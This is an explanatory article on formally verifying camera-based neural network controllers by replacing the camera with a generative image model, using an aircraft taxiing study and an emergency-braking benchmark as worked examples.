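# Verifying camera-based controllers through generative models of their images

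## Why put a generative model where the camera was?

A camera-based controller steers a vehicle or robot using images from its camera. Most current designs pass each image to a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of internal numbers that engineers fit to example data. Formal verification means trying to prove mathematically that a system stays safe under every condition in a stated range, whereas simulations and road tests only sample those conditions.

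Verification has advanced considerably for controllers that take a few measured quantities as input, such as speed and distance. It is hard to even begin for camera-based controllers, because a proof needs a description of every input the system might receive, and nobody has one for images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) proposed training a second network to produce images, putting it where the camera was, and proving properties of the combined system.

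### The control loop

An aircraft taxiing down a runway makes a convenient case, because two numbers describe its situation well enough: its distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the runway. Together they form the state. A camera on the wing takes a picture. A perception network, meaning the network that estimates the state from an image, outputs its estimate of the two numbers. A simple steering law turns the estimate into a wheel angle, the aircraft rolls on, and the camera takes its next picture from a new state. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, write one turn of this loop as

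x' = D(x, C(P(x, e)))

Here x is the present state and x' is the next one. P is the camera, and e is the environment, meaning everything besides the state that affects the image, such as the weather or the paint on the car ahead. C maps images to commands, so it includes both the perception network and the steering law. D is the dynamics, the physics that moves the vehicle to its next state under a given command.

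For the taxiing aircraft, D can be written in two lines of trigonometry, and C is a file of weights that an engineer can open and evaluate. P is the difficult part, because no interpretable equation leads from a physical state to a pixel image (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*).

The feedback loop also changes what must be proved. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) distinguishes open-loop verification, which concerns only a network's inputs and outputs, from closed-loop verification, which concerns how the network and the physical system affect each other over time. A one-metre error in a distance estimate may be harmless if the estimate from the next image corrects it, but the same error repeated at every step can take an aircraft off the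 runway.

### What a verifier answers

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of permitted inputs and a condition on the outputs, and tries to determine whether every permitted input gives an output that meets the condition. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) calls the input set the precondition and the condition on the outputs the postcondition. The verifier may report that the postcondition always holds, or it may supply a counterexample, which is a permitted input whose output violates it. It may also return "unknown" because time ran out or its calculations were too coarse.

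A verifier is sound if every property it declares true is true. It is complete if it can also prove every true property, given enough time, and incomplete if it will always return "unknown" for some true properties. An engineer can tolerate incompleteness, but a wrong "holds" defeats the purpose of verification. The field's annual competition scores verifiers accordingly. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct verdict earned 10 points, an "unknown" earned none and an incorrect verdict lost 150.

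A sound verifier's proof may not hold for the deployed network, because the verifier treats the network as a formula over real numbers, while the hardware rounds. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks with hidden behaviour that such differences trigger, and misled every verifier they tested.

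The dominant technique is bound propagation: computing guaranteed limits on a network's output by passing sets of inputs through it layer by layer. The first layer of Kwiatkowska and Zhang's worked example is small enough to follow by hand. Two inputs, a and b, each lie between −1 and 1, and two neurons compute

z₁ = ReLU(a + b) and z₂ = ReLU(a − b),

where ReLU leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero. Add an output y = z₁ + z₂, and ask whether y can ever exceed 2.5.

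Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Both a + b and a − b lie in [−2, 2], so both neurons lie in [0, 2] and y lies in [0, 4]. These limits are correct, but 4 is above 2.5, so the verdict is "unknown". The interval [0, 4] is an overapproximation, a computed set that contains every possible outcome and usually some impossible ones. It includes impossible values here because interval arithmetic doesn't account for the neurons sharing their inputs. z₁ reaches 2 only at a = b = 1, and z₂ only at a = 1 and b = −1, so no input makes both neurons equal 2.

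Linear bounds keep some of that connection. On [−2, 2], ReLU(h) never rises above the line 1 + h/2, so z₁ is at most 1 + (a + b)/2 and z₂ is at most 1 + (a − b)/2. In the sum, b cancels, so y ≤ 2 + a ≤ 3. This bound is tighter but still above 2.5. Splitting the input square at a = 0 and computing new lines for each half lowers the limit on y to 1.33 for the negative half and 2.67 for the positive half. Splitting the positive half again at a = 0.5 gives limits of 1.8 and 2.4 for its two pieces. Now y stays below 2.5 on every piece, so the property holds. This repeated splitting and bounding is called branch and bound.

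The true maximum of y is 2. A complete method can find it by checking the four on-off patterns of the two neurons, since y is linear within each pattern (0, a + b, a − b or 2a). But n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. *E-Globe* (2026) attributes the poor scaling of complete verifiers to the NP-completeness of exact verification, which means that no fast general algorithm for it is known. Strong tools therefore use bounds that are quick to compute wherever these suffice, and split the problem into cases only where they don't. One of these tools, α,β-CROWN, won the 2026 competition, and according to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), tools based on bound propagation have won every recent edition.

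### From one step to many

To reason about the closed loop, a verifier needs its reachable set, which contains every state the loop can reach from a given set of initial states. The verifier passes the whole initial set through the loop to get the states possible after one step, then repeats this with each resulting set. As an invented example, suppose a vehicle starts within 1 metre of the centreline, and each step halves its offset, give or take 0.1 metres of perception error. The offset is at most 0.6 metres after one step, then 0.4, then 0.3, and the bound approaches 0.2. If the edge of the lane is 1.5 metres from the centreline, the vehicle never reaches it. Computing one interval per step is therefore enough to cover infinitely many trajectories.

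Computing exact reachable sets is intractable for realistic systems, so tools compute overapproximations. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) explains that this is enough to prove safety, because if the larger set avoids the unsafe states, so does the true set inside it. If the larger set includes an unsafe state, the system may still be unable to reach that state, so Katz and colleagues mark such cases "inconclusive". To keep the sets manageable, they also divide the state space into a grid of small rectangles, or cells. The verifier bounds the commands possible within each cell, and from those bounds one can work out which cells the vehicle may enter next.

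### What goes wrong in pixel space

One could, in principle, give the verifier C alone, with the pixels as its inputs, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. The state in the taxiing study has two dimensions, and dividing each into ten gives 100 cells. The images, even after cropping and shrinking to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels, have 128 dimensions. Dividing each pixel only into light and dark gives 2¹²⁸ cells, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

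Input size alone does not necessarily rule out verification, since bound propagation can work without a grid. The 2026 competition included queries on VGG16, an image classifier, that perturb all 150,528 of its pixel values at once. The worse problem is that there is no formula for the precondition. Katz and colleagues observe that stating it for the taxiing aircraft would require defining all the images in pixel space that look like a runway.

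Most researchers had therefore settled for a smaller question, adversarial robustness. They take one recorded image, let every pixel change by up to a small amount ε, and try to prove that the network's output stays acceptable for every image in the resulting "ball", which is easy to define. In one benchmark of the 2026 competition, ε is 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale of a digital image. Faint sensor noise may fit inside such a ball. A change in lighting or a skid mark, the two examples Katz and colleagues give, generally will not, nor will a shadow across the tarmac, because each shifts whole regions of the image by many steps.

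Widening the ball does not solve the problem. If ε is large enough for a white marking to turn as black as a skid mark, every other pixel can change by as much, independently of its neighbours. The ball then also contains images of runways with no markings and images of pure static. No controller can steer correctly on those images, so the property is false however well the controller handles the images a camera on a wing would record.

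Some researchers instead model the camera's geometry explicitly, so that the image can be computed from the state by projection. According to Geng and colleagues, this works well in structured settings, such as runway landing or lane keeping, but poorly in unstructured ones.

### Networks that generate images

A noise ball contains no information about which pixel changes go together. The manifold hypothesis, a common working assumption in machine learning, is that pixel changes in realistic images are very tightly linked. An 8 by 16 grid filled with random shades of grey almost always looks like static. Images that look like a runway are supposed to lie in a thin, curved, low-dimensional part of the 128-dimensional space, called the image manifold. The intuition is that only a few things vary in the scene, such as the aircraft's position, its angle and the light, so a few numbers ought to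 be enough to specify an image.

A generator is a neural network that produces an image from a few input numbers. The best-known way to train one is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which pairs the generator with a discriminator, a second network that outputs the probability q that an image came from the recorded data. Training adjusts the discriminator so that q rises on recorded images and falls on generated ones. It also adjusts the generator to minimise the average of log(1 − q) over generated images, which pushes q towards 1 on those images. In a plain GAN, the generator's inputs are random numbers, and nothing ties an image to a position on the runway.

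A conditional GAN (cGAN) ties each image to a state by giving the state to both networks. A realistic picture of the centreline now scores poorly if it does not match the state given with it. Besides the state, the generator still takes random inputs, called latent variables, which account for differences between images taken at the same state. The taxiing study uses two, meant to capture such things as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

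A variational autoencoder can also supply the generator. Its encoder compresses each recorded image into a small cloud of latent values, and its decoder rebuilds the image from a point drawn from that cloud. Training penalises both rebuilding errors and clouds that stray from a standard bell curve, so that points later drawn from the bell curve decode into plausible images. After training, the decoder alone serves as the generator.

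In this literature, "world model" has a narrow meaning. It is a decoder that maps states to images, which researchers train by regression on recorded images, without a discriminator. Geng and colleagues use one without latent variables. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) adds a few latent variables that represent physical quantities such as lighting.

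However it is trained, a network with two state inputs and two latent inputs generates images that form a surface of at most four dimensions in its 128-dimensional output space. A real image, with its own noise and rounding, will almost never lie exactly on that surface. Katz and colleagues thought their generator was unlikely to reproduce even its training images exactly.

### The sentence that gets proved

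Write G(x, z) for the image that the generator produces at state x with latent values z, and put it in the place of P(x, e):

x' = D(x, C(G(x, z)))

The result is the surrogate system, the control loop with the generator in place of the camera. The values z range over a latent box Z, with one interval for each latent variable. The generator outputs what C takes as input, so the two can be joined into a single network whose only inputs are x and z. The pixels remain as a middle layer, but nobody has to specify a set of them. Ladner and colleagues list an effective input dimension of 4 for the joined taxiing network and 5 for road-scene generators that are each joined to a network that estimates the distance to the car ahead. The effective input dimension for VGG16 is about 150,000.

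With so few inputs, the methods that researchers built for state-based controllers apply again. The safety properties carry over without translation, because "the aircraft stays on the runway" was a statement about states all along. What changes is the range of images in the claim. Cai and colleagues illustrate the change with a car 5 metres ahead, and the same shift occurs in the closed loop:

| | The sentence one wanted to prove | The sentence that gets proved |
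|---|---|---|
| One image | For every image of a car 5 metres ahead, the network outputs 5 metres. | For every image that this generator can produce of a car 5 metres ahead, the network outputs 5 metres. |
| The closed loop | From every initial state, and for every sequence of environments e, the vehicle avoids the unsafe states. | From every initial state, and for every sequence of latent values z in Z, the surrogate system avoids the unsafe states. |

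The statements in the middle column describe what a passenger cares about, but they are not yet mathematical because P and the set of possible environments are undefined. Those in the right column are precise enough for a verifier. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with the cGAN does not guarantee safety in the real world, but they defend the method as an analysis that goes beyond simulation and testing. A proof about the surrogate system applies to the vehicle only to the extent that the generated images represent the camera's.

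The proved sentence is stronger than the other in one respect and weaker in another. In the formulation of Akinwande and colleagues, the latent values may change freely at every step, so if one of them controls brightness, the proof has to cover a scene that flickers between dusk and noon from frame to frame. But the proof doesn't cover anything the generator cannot draw, such as an obstacle absent from its training images. The analyst also chooses Z, and a smaller box makes the statement easier to prove but weaker.

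The generator doesn't have to match the camera pixel by pixel. Geng and colleagues point out that the image affects the loop only through the controller, so C(G(x, z)) must be close to C(P(x, e)). For example, the generated sky can be the wrong shade of grey as long as the controller gives the same steering command.

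## How was an aircraft taxiing controller verified through an image generator?

Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso, Christopher Strong and Mykel Kochenderfer presented their taxiing study at a conference in 2021 and published a journal version in 2022. They wanted to know whether the controller would ever guide the aircraft off the runway and whether it would keep the aircraft near the centre, as Katz (2023) later put it in *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis*. To answer these questions, they verified the surrogate system. They also measured the generator's recall, the share of real images that lie close to some generated image.

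### The aircraft and its controller

The controller is a small version of TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's position from a camera on the right wing. Boeing's main requirement, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, built the small version and set a looser limit, counting a run as a failure once the aircraft was more than 10 metres from the centreline. Katz and colleagues kept the 10-metre limit.

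The aircraft was a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxiing at a steady 5 metres per second in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. A camera on its wing took a colour picture of 200 by 360 pixels once per second. Julian and colleagues cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converted the rest to greyscale and divided it into 128 square boxes. They kept only the average of the 16 brightest pixels in each box, so that thin strips of white paint would still show at the lower resolution. They then shifted all 128 values so that their average was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. This removes any uniform change in brightness, so the generator doesn't have to model it.

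The perception network that reads these images has only 32 ReLU neurons: a convolutional layer, which applies the same eight filters to each half of the image, and two further layers of eight neurons. Julian and colleagues kept it small partly so that a verifier could finish sooner. Its two outputs are p̂, an estimate of the crosstrack position p (the distance from the centreline), and θ̂, an estimate of the heading error θ. In the version that Katz and colleagues verified, a steering law turns them into an angle φ for the front wheel:

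φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂

Positions are in metres and angles in degrees. If the angles were in radians, the control law would give a steering command of more than a full turn of the wheel at the runway's edge. An aircraft 3 metres to the positive side of the centreline and pointing straight ahead gets a command of about −2.2 degrees, which turns it gently back. If every estimate were exact, the aircraft would be about half a metre off centre ten seconds later.

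The physical model advances in time steps of Δt = 0.05 seconds:

p′ = p + vΔt sin θ

θ′ = θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

Here v is the aircraft's speed (5 metres per second) and L is the distance between its front and back wheels (5 metres). Because v/L equals 1 per second, a small wheel angle of, say, 2 degrees turns the aircraft about 2 degrees every second.

Julian and colleagues had already tested this design in 400 simulations under four cloud conditions, with the aircraft starting up to 5 metres off centre and up to 20 degrees off heading. After 20 seconds the aircraft was on average 0.29 metres from the centreline and never much more than 1 metre from it. They then searched for small image disturbances that would make the controller fail. When each pixel could change by at most 0.027, they found no failure. With a limit of 0.028, about seven steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale, they found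 a sequence of 26 disturbed images that steered the aircraft off the taxiway.

Neither result answers the questions that Katz and colleagues asked. The 400 runs are only samples. An optimiser chose the disturbances for their effect on the steering, so there is no particular reason to expect a camera to produce them.

### A generator small enough to verify

Katz and colleagues collected 10,000 images from X-Plane, cropped and shrank them to 8 by 16 pixels, and labelled each with the crosstrack position and heading error at which the simulator had rendered it. The generator learned to produce these small images directly, so the proof does not cover the cropping and shrinking or involve the 216,000 colour values of the original picture.

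The image depends on the aircraft's downtrack position, meaning how far along the runway it has come, as well as on p and θ. An aircraft rolling parallel to the centreline keeps the same p and θ while the dashes of the line move through its view. Katz and colleagues could leave downtrack position out of the state because neither the dynamics nor the safety properties depend on it. The two latent variables therefore have to account for its effect on the image. Neither variable has an assigned meaning, and adversarial training does not determine which latent values produce which arrangement of dashes.

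They first trained a deep convolutional GAN (DCGAN), a standard design whose generator starts from a coarse grid of features and enlarges it layer by layer into a picture. According to Akinwande and colleagues, it had 2.76 million parameters. The verification tools could not handle a network like that. Cai and colleagues note that most tools for closed-loop verification did not support convolutional layers, and that the networks in the 2023 competition for such tools generally had a few dozen neurons and at most six layers.

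So Katz and colleagues trained a second, simpler generator to imitate the first, a technique called distillation. They chose a state and latent values, used the DCGAN to produce the image, and adjusted the small network until it gave nearly the same 128 pixel values for the same four inputs. The small network has four fully connected layers of 256 ReLU neurons and a final layer that outputs the pixels. It has about 232,000 parameters, a twelfth as many as the DCGAN.

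The small network is trained on images from the large DCGAN instead of the recorded images because recorded images come without latent values, which exist only in the generator. A network given only the state would learn the average of all the images recorded at that state, and the dashes would blur into a continuous grey line. The DCGAN returns a definite image for any state and any latent values, so it can provide as many complete training examples as the small network needs.

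Katz and colleagues also tried a shortcut, training the small network itself against a discriminator, and they show the results beside those of the DCGAN and the distilled network. They rejected this version because its images matched the recorded ones less well. A discriminator gives the small network one number for the whole image, whereas distillation gives it a target for every pixel.

Distilling the DCGAN into the small network lost little accuracy. Akinwande and colleagues later compared the output of both generators with images held out from training. The root-mean-square pixel error was 0.0414 for the DCGAN and 0.0407 for the small network. Structural similarity, a score that equals 1 for identical images, was 0.855 and 0.849. Most of the difference between generated and recorded images therefore came from the DCGAN.

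### Bounding the steering angle

The joined network has 1,024 ReLU neurons from the generator and 32 from the perception network. The steering law is linear, so it can be added as a final layer that outputs the steering angle φ.

Katz and colleagues divided the state space into a grid of 128 by 128 cells. In the version that Cai and colleagues describe, the grid covers positions from −11 to 11 metres and heading errors from −30 to 30 degrees, so each cell spans about 0.17 metres and 0.47 degrees. For each cell, the verifier must find the smallest and largest steering angles that any state in the cell can produce with any latent values in the latent box. The box runs from −0.8 to 0.8 in both variables, slightly narrower than the range used in training. This gives 32,768 optimisation problems, two for each of the 16,384 cells.

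The bounds come from DeepZ, a form of bound propagation that writes every neuron's value as a sum of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. The four inputs supply the first unknowns. Linear layers only add and scale such sums, so they introduce no error. Error enters at a ReLU whose input h may be either negative or positive. If h lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, DeepZ replaces ReLU(h) with

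λh + μ + μe, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −λl/2.

The new unknown e again lies between −1 and 1. The formula describes a sloping band that contains the true ReLU curve. In the earlier example with two neurons, ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(a − b), both inputs lie between −2 and 2, so λ and μ are both 1/2. Adding the two outputs gives a + 1 + (e₁ + e₂)/2. The b terms cancel because DeepZ tracks how both neurons depend on b. The upper limit is 3, the same as with the linear bounds in the earlier example. The lower limit is −1, although a sum of two ReLUs can never be negative.

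With a thousand neurons, such errors add up, so Katz and colleagues combined DeepZ with branch and bound. To find the largest steering angle in a cell, the program repeatedly splits the four-dimensional box of states and latent values, each time splitting the piece with the highest upper limit on the angle. It also evaluates the network at particular points to find angles that actually occur, and stops once the highest remaining limit is close enough to the largest angle found. That limit is valid no matter when the program stops.

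### One cell, worked through

An example cell covers positions from 2.922 to 3.094 metres and heading errors from 0 to 0.469 degrees. The speed, wheelbase and time step are those of the study. With exact estimates of the state, the steering law would give angles between −2.50 and −2.16 degrees. The perception network makes errors, and the generator can draw many images for each state, so the verifier's range will be wider. The range assumed here, −3.5 to −1.5 degrees, is illustrative and does not come from the study.

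The next state is easy to bound because, in this region, a larger position, heading error or steering angle never leads to a smaller position or heading error after the update. The upper and lower limits of the inputs therefore give the upper and lower limits of the next state. One update of 0.05 seconds changes the heading error by between −0.175 and −0.075 degrees and moves the aircraft sideways by at most 2 millimetres.

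It would be a mistake to look up the successor cells at this point. The time step of the physics is not the interval between images. Cai and colleagues and Akinwande and colleagues both state that the controller runs at 1 hertz, so the front wheel keeps the same angle for 20 updates before the next image can change it. The states that matter are those after a full second:

| | At the start | After one update (0.05 s) | After 20 updates (1 s) |
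|---|---|---|---|
| Position (m) | 2.922 to 3.094 | 2.922 to 3.096 | 2.777 to 3.072 |
| Heading error (degrees) | 0 to 0.469 | −0.175 to 0.394 | −3.504 to −1.032 |
| Cells touched | 1 | 4 | 12 |

After one second, the aircraft points back towards the centreline and has begun to move inwards, whichever state in the cell it started from. Its possible states then span two columns and six rows of the grid, which gives 12 successor cells. Cai and colleagues analysed an actual cell with the same method and found 18 successors.

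The result includes states the aircraft cannot reach. For example, the table allows a position of 3.07 metres with a heading error of −3.5 degrees, but only hard steering produces that heading, and hard steering also carries the aircraft further in. The method misses this connection because it computes the ranges for position and heading error separately. It also counts a whole cell as reachable when the range covers only part of it, which adds a further third to the area.

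### From successor cells to proofs

Once every cell has its list of successors, the neural networks are no longer needed. Both questions are then about a finite graph of 16,384 cells, with arrows from each cell to its successors.

Katz and colleagues answered the first question, whether the aircraft can leave the runway, with dynamic programming, which computes the answer for each cell from the answers for its successors. Cells beyond the 10-metre limit start with the value 1 and all others with 0. The program goes through the map, changing a cell's value to 1 if any of its successors has the value 1, and repeats this until nothing changes. The process must end because there are finitely many cells and values only change from 0 to 1.

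A cell that still has the value 0 has no path of any length to the edge. This proves that the surrogate system, starting from any state in that cell, stays on the runway for as long as it runs, whichever latent values occur. For the cell worked through above to keep the value 0, all 12 of its successors would have to keep it too, as would all of their successors.

For the second question they worked forwards. They marked every cell that overlaps the starting set (positions from −10 to 10 metres and heading errors from −10 to 10 degrees), which comes to 5,192 cells on the grid described above. They then replaced the marked cells with all of their successors, and repeated this for each second of taxiing. If the set of marked cells is the same after two consecutive steps, it will never change again, so a finite calculation shows that the aircraft stays within those cells indefinitely.

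### Which states are safe

The proof covers starting positions across the whole width of the runway if the heading error is small enough. The cells without a guarantee are mainly those where the aircraft is close to an edge and points towards it. In some of these, no steering could keep the aircraft within the limit. For example, at 9.5 metres off centre and 30 degrees off heading, the aircraft moves sideways at 2.5 metres per second and crosses the limit after a fifth of a second, by which time the steering has turned its nose only about 4 degrees.

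Other cells are inconclusive only because overapproximation can add an arrow to a cell the aircraft can't reach, and a single such arrow can create a path to the edge. Showing that a cell is unsafe requires a simulated run that leaves the runway. Later methods with tighter bounds remove many of the false arrows.

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues provide a rough estimate of how much of the state space is safe. They reran the analysis at one image per second with a modified method and obtained a guarantee for 90% of the space, but this figure has weaker support than the original proof. They described the network in each cell by a linear formula plus a margin of error, and when they used two leading verifiers to check those margins, the tools gave no answer for about 80% of the cells.

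On the second question, the set of reachable cells shrank towards the centre of the runway and stopped changing after 16 seconds. In a plot from the journal version, reproduced by ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues, this takes 20 seconds, and when Cai and colleagues reran the method it took 22. These differences matter little because the guarantee depends on whether the set stops changing. In the rerun by Cai and colleagues, 661 cells remained at the end, about an eighth of the starting number.

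The two results cover different starting states. The starting set for convergence includes an aircraft exactly 10 metres off centre with its nose 10 degrees outward, which is over the limit after the first update whatever the controller does. The forward calculation can still follow this aircraft, because the grid extends to 11 metres, and shows that it comes back. So from some starting states, the aircraft leaves the runway before converging to the centre.

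Both statements concern generated images. To test whether the generator was a fair substitute for X-Plane in the closed loop, Katz and colleagues simulated taxiing runs with images from each. The aircraft followed similar paths. Comparing paths is more relevant than comparing pixels, but it could miss a rare view of the runway for which the two kinds of image lead to different commands. X-Plane is a flight simulator, so the comparison included no real camera images.

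The proof also does not contradict the failure that Julian and colleagues found. Their 26 disturbed images contained noise that an optimiser had tailored to the network's weaknesses. The generator was trained on undisturbed images and has only two latent variables, so it can hardly produce such noise. A controller can therefore be provably safe on every image from this generator and still leave the taxiway when each pixel is off by 0.028.

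## Why are the computed bounds too loose, and how much can now be proved?

The taxiing analysis left some safe cells inconclusive because its overapproximations grow from one step to the next. Cai and colleagues traced this growth to what they call one-step error and multi-step error, and proposed a remedy for each.

### One-step and multi-step error

One-step error arises when the verifier bounds the command first and the next state afterwards. Suppose a vehicle is between 1 and 2 metres from the centreline, and at each step the controller moves it back by 60% of its offset x. The next offset is x − 0.6x = 0.4x, which lies between 0.4 and 0.8 metres. The original taxiing method would first bound the correction between 0.6 and 1.2 metres, then subtract that range from the range of offsets. The resulting range, from 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 to 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 metres, is four times as wide as the true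 one. Its upper end combines an offset of 2 metres with a correction that the controller makes only at 1 metre.

On a grid of 1-metre cells, the true range fits inside one cell. The computed range overlaps three cells, including the one where the vehicle started, so the verifier cannot rule out that the vehicle stays there forever.

Multi-step error would remain even if the verifier computed each step exactly, because the method records only whole cells. It stores the range from 0.4 to 0.8 metres as the cell from 0 to 1. After the second step, the vehicle is between 0.16 and 0.32 metres from the centreline, but a calculation that starts from the whole cell gives 0 to 0.4 metres. The method again stores this as the cell from 0 to 1, so the computed set stops shrinking even though the vehicle keeps approaching the centreline.

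### Composition and unrolling

To reduce one-step error, Cai and colleagues bound the next state directly. They compose the dynamics with the generator and the controller, so the verifier bounds an expression like x − 0.6x as a whole and its terms can cancel.

The simpler method is to add the dynamics to the network as a final layer and pass the combined network to a standard verifier. This failed for the taxiing aircraft because the verifier, α,β-CROWN, produced infinite bounds. Bound propagation starts with rough limits on the steering angle, and here those limits went past 90 degrees, where the tangent in the heading equation is infinite.

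Cai and colleagues then turned to star sets. A star set is a centre point plus a weighted sum of direction vectors, with linear constraints on the weights. Its sides can slant, and it preserves the link between the input state and the resulting command because the same weights describe both. The verifier nnenum can represent the exact output of a ReLU network as a collection of star sets. To pass these sets through the dynamics, Cai and colleagues replaced the sine and tangent with straight-line approximations and added a margin to cover the largest possible error. The method is limited to ReLU networks of moderate size because it must analyse the network exactly.

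Unrolling is a way to reduce multi-step error by returning to the grid less often. It chains two copies of the generator, controller and dynamics into one larger network that maps a state to the state two steps later. Each copy has its own latent variables because the image may change between steps, so the two-step taxiing network has six inputs instead of four. The analysis still has to compute the one-step sets, since the aircraft might leave the runway after one step and be back after two.

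For a single starting cell, star sets reduce the number of successors from 18 to 13. After two steps, the original method marks 55 cells as reachable, the one-step star-set method 40 and the two-step method 25. Starting from the full set of initial states, the three methods converge to 661, 383 and 240 cells, respectively. The original method's final set is 175% larger than the two-step method's.

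Some proofs succeed only with the tighter sets. When Cai and colleagues doubled the width and height of the cells, the first two methods could no longer prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, but the two-step method could. With a less thoroughly trained controller, the original method failed and both new ones succeeded. But the two-step analysis took 3,955 hours of computing time, compared with 51 hours for the one-step analysis, for a network with only about a thousand neurons and 128-pixel images.

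### The emergency braking benchmark

Cai and colleagues also introduced a harder problem, in which a car has to stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. The images come from CARLA, a driving simulator, and measure 32 by 32 pixels, in greyscale or colour. The state is the distance d to the obstacle (0 to 60 metres) and the car's speed v (0 to 30 metres per second). A grid of 100 by 100 cells divides this space, so each cell spans 0.6 metres and 0.3 metres per second.

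A perception network estimates the distance from the image. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning, takes this estimate and the true speed and outputs a braking command u between 0 and 1, 20 times per second. With the constants that Akinwande and colleagues read from the released model, the dynamics are

d′ = d − 0.05v

v′ = v − 0.05(2.53 + 5.40u)

The generator produces each image from the distance and four latent variables. Each latent variable lies between −0.01 and 0.01, a far narrower range than in the taxiing study. The car is safe if it stops before the distance reaches zero.

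The outcome in many cells follows from these equations alone, whatever the camera shows. Even with no braking command, the car slows by 2.53 metres per second every second and stops within about v²/5.06 metres. By this formula, with a small correction for the time step, the car always stops in time without braking from about 3,775 of the 10,000 cells. With full braking it needs about v²/15.86 metres, and about 3,300 cells contain a state from which it cannot stop in time even then. The outcome depends on the controller only in the remaining 2,900 or so cells.

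### Why slower control is easier to verify

Cai and colleagues first ran 5,000 simulations from random points in each cell and found collisions in 3,463 cells. They then tried to prove the others safe. The greyscale networks were too large for exact analysis with star sets, and they were not purely ReLU. But the car's dynamics are linear, so the simpler kind of composition worked here.

When it analysed one step at a time, the method proved no cell safe, not even the one where the car is 60 metres away and almost stationary. The speed in that cell is at most 0.3 metres per second, so the car moves at most 1.5 centimetres in a 0.05-second step. But a car that starts at the near edge of the cell crosses into the next one, and the method marks all of that next cell as reachable, then repeats the error at the following step. In the computation, the car therefore advances 0.6 metres per step,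 or 12 metres per second, however slowly the real car is moving.

This would be harmless if the computed car stopped, but the grid also prevents it from stopping. To lose 0.3 metres per second in one step, the car must decelerate at 6 metres per second squared. With gentler braking, part of the computed range stays in the lowest row of speeds, and rounding up to whole cells makes every speed up to 0.3 possible again. The computed car therefore keeps creeping forward until it reaches the obstacle. A deceleration of 3 is enough if the method returns to the grid only after two steps, and 2 is enough after three. The car decelerates faster than 2 even without a braking command.

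Unrolling two and three steps did raise the number of proved cells, to 384 and 2,669. That left 3,868 cells inconclusive, and longer chains took too long to analyse. Cai and colleagues therefore also reduced the control rate, so that more time passes in each step:

| Control rate | Steps unrolled | Time between returns to the grid | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Hz | 1 | 0.05 s | 0 |
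| 20 Hz | 2 | 0.10 s | 384 |
| 10 Hz | 1 | 0.10 s | 390 |
| 20 Hz | 3 | 0.15 s | 2,669 |
| 5 Hz | 1 | 0.20 s | 2,859 |
| 10 Hz | 2 | 0.20 s | 2,892 |
| 10 Hz | 3 | 0.30 s | 5,739 |
| 5 Hz | 2 | 0.40 s | 5,883 |
| 5 Hz | 3 | 0.60 s | 6,035 |

(An appendix to the paper prints the labels of the 5 Hz and 20 Hz results the wrong way round, as its main text shows.)

The number of proofs depends almost entirely on the time between returns to the grid, and hardly at all on whether that time is one slow step or two fast ones. Lowering the control rate reduces the inconclusive share of the grid from 38.7% to 7.4% at 10 Hz and 3.5% at 5 Hz. But the car then reacts to older images, so control gets slightly worse, and the number of cells with a simulated collision rises by 1.7% at 10 Hz and 4.4% at 5 Hz. Slowing the controller down to make safety easier to prove would therefore make the car slightly more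 dangerous.

### Deciding every cell

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues settled all 10,000 cells of the greyscale benchmark at the original 20 Hz, using the generator that Cai and colleagues released. Their procedure tries a series of methods on each cell until one succeeds.

The program first searches for a collision, a step called falsification. It simulates thousands of runs from random states and latent values in the cell, and recomputes any collision in higher-precision arithmetic. If the collision is confirmed, the program marks the whole cell as falsified, even if most of its states are safe.

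If the search finds nothing, forward analysis bounds the states that the car can reach from the cell at each of up to 238 steps. That is 11.9 seconds, just long enough for a car at 30 metres per second to stop without braking. The important change from the earlier method is that the program never rounds these bounds up to whole cells. It declares the cell safe if the lower bound on the distance stays above zero until the upper bound on the speed reaches zero.

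When these bounds are too loose, the program adjusts the slopes of the lines that bound each ReLU and divides the cell into 4, 16 or 36 smaller ones, all of which must pass. It then uses symbolic analysis on any cells that remain unproved, bounding several unrolled steps at once, much as Cai and colleagues did.

Backward analysis comes last. It starts from the collision and computes a set that contains every state from which the car could still hit the obstacle in the time left. The forward analysis can then stop at any step where its bounds lie entirely outside this set. For example, a car 5 metres away and moving at 2 metres per second needs at most about 0.8 metres to stop, so the analysis doesn't need to follow it any further.

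| | Cai and colleagues | Akinwande and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 2,669 | 6,536 |
| Falsified | 3,463 | 3,464 |
| Unresolved | 3,868 | 0 |

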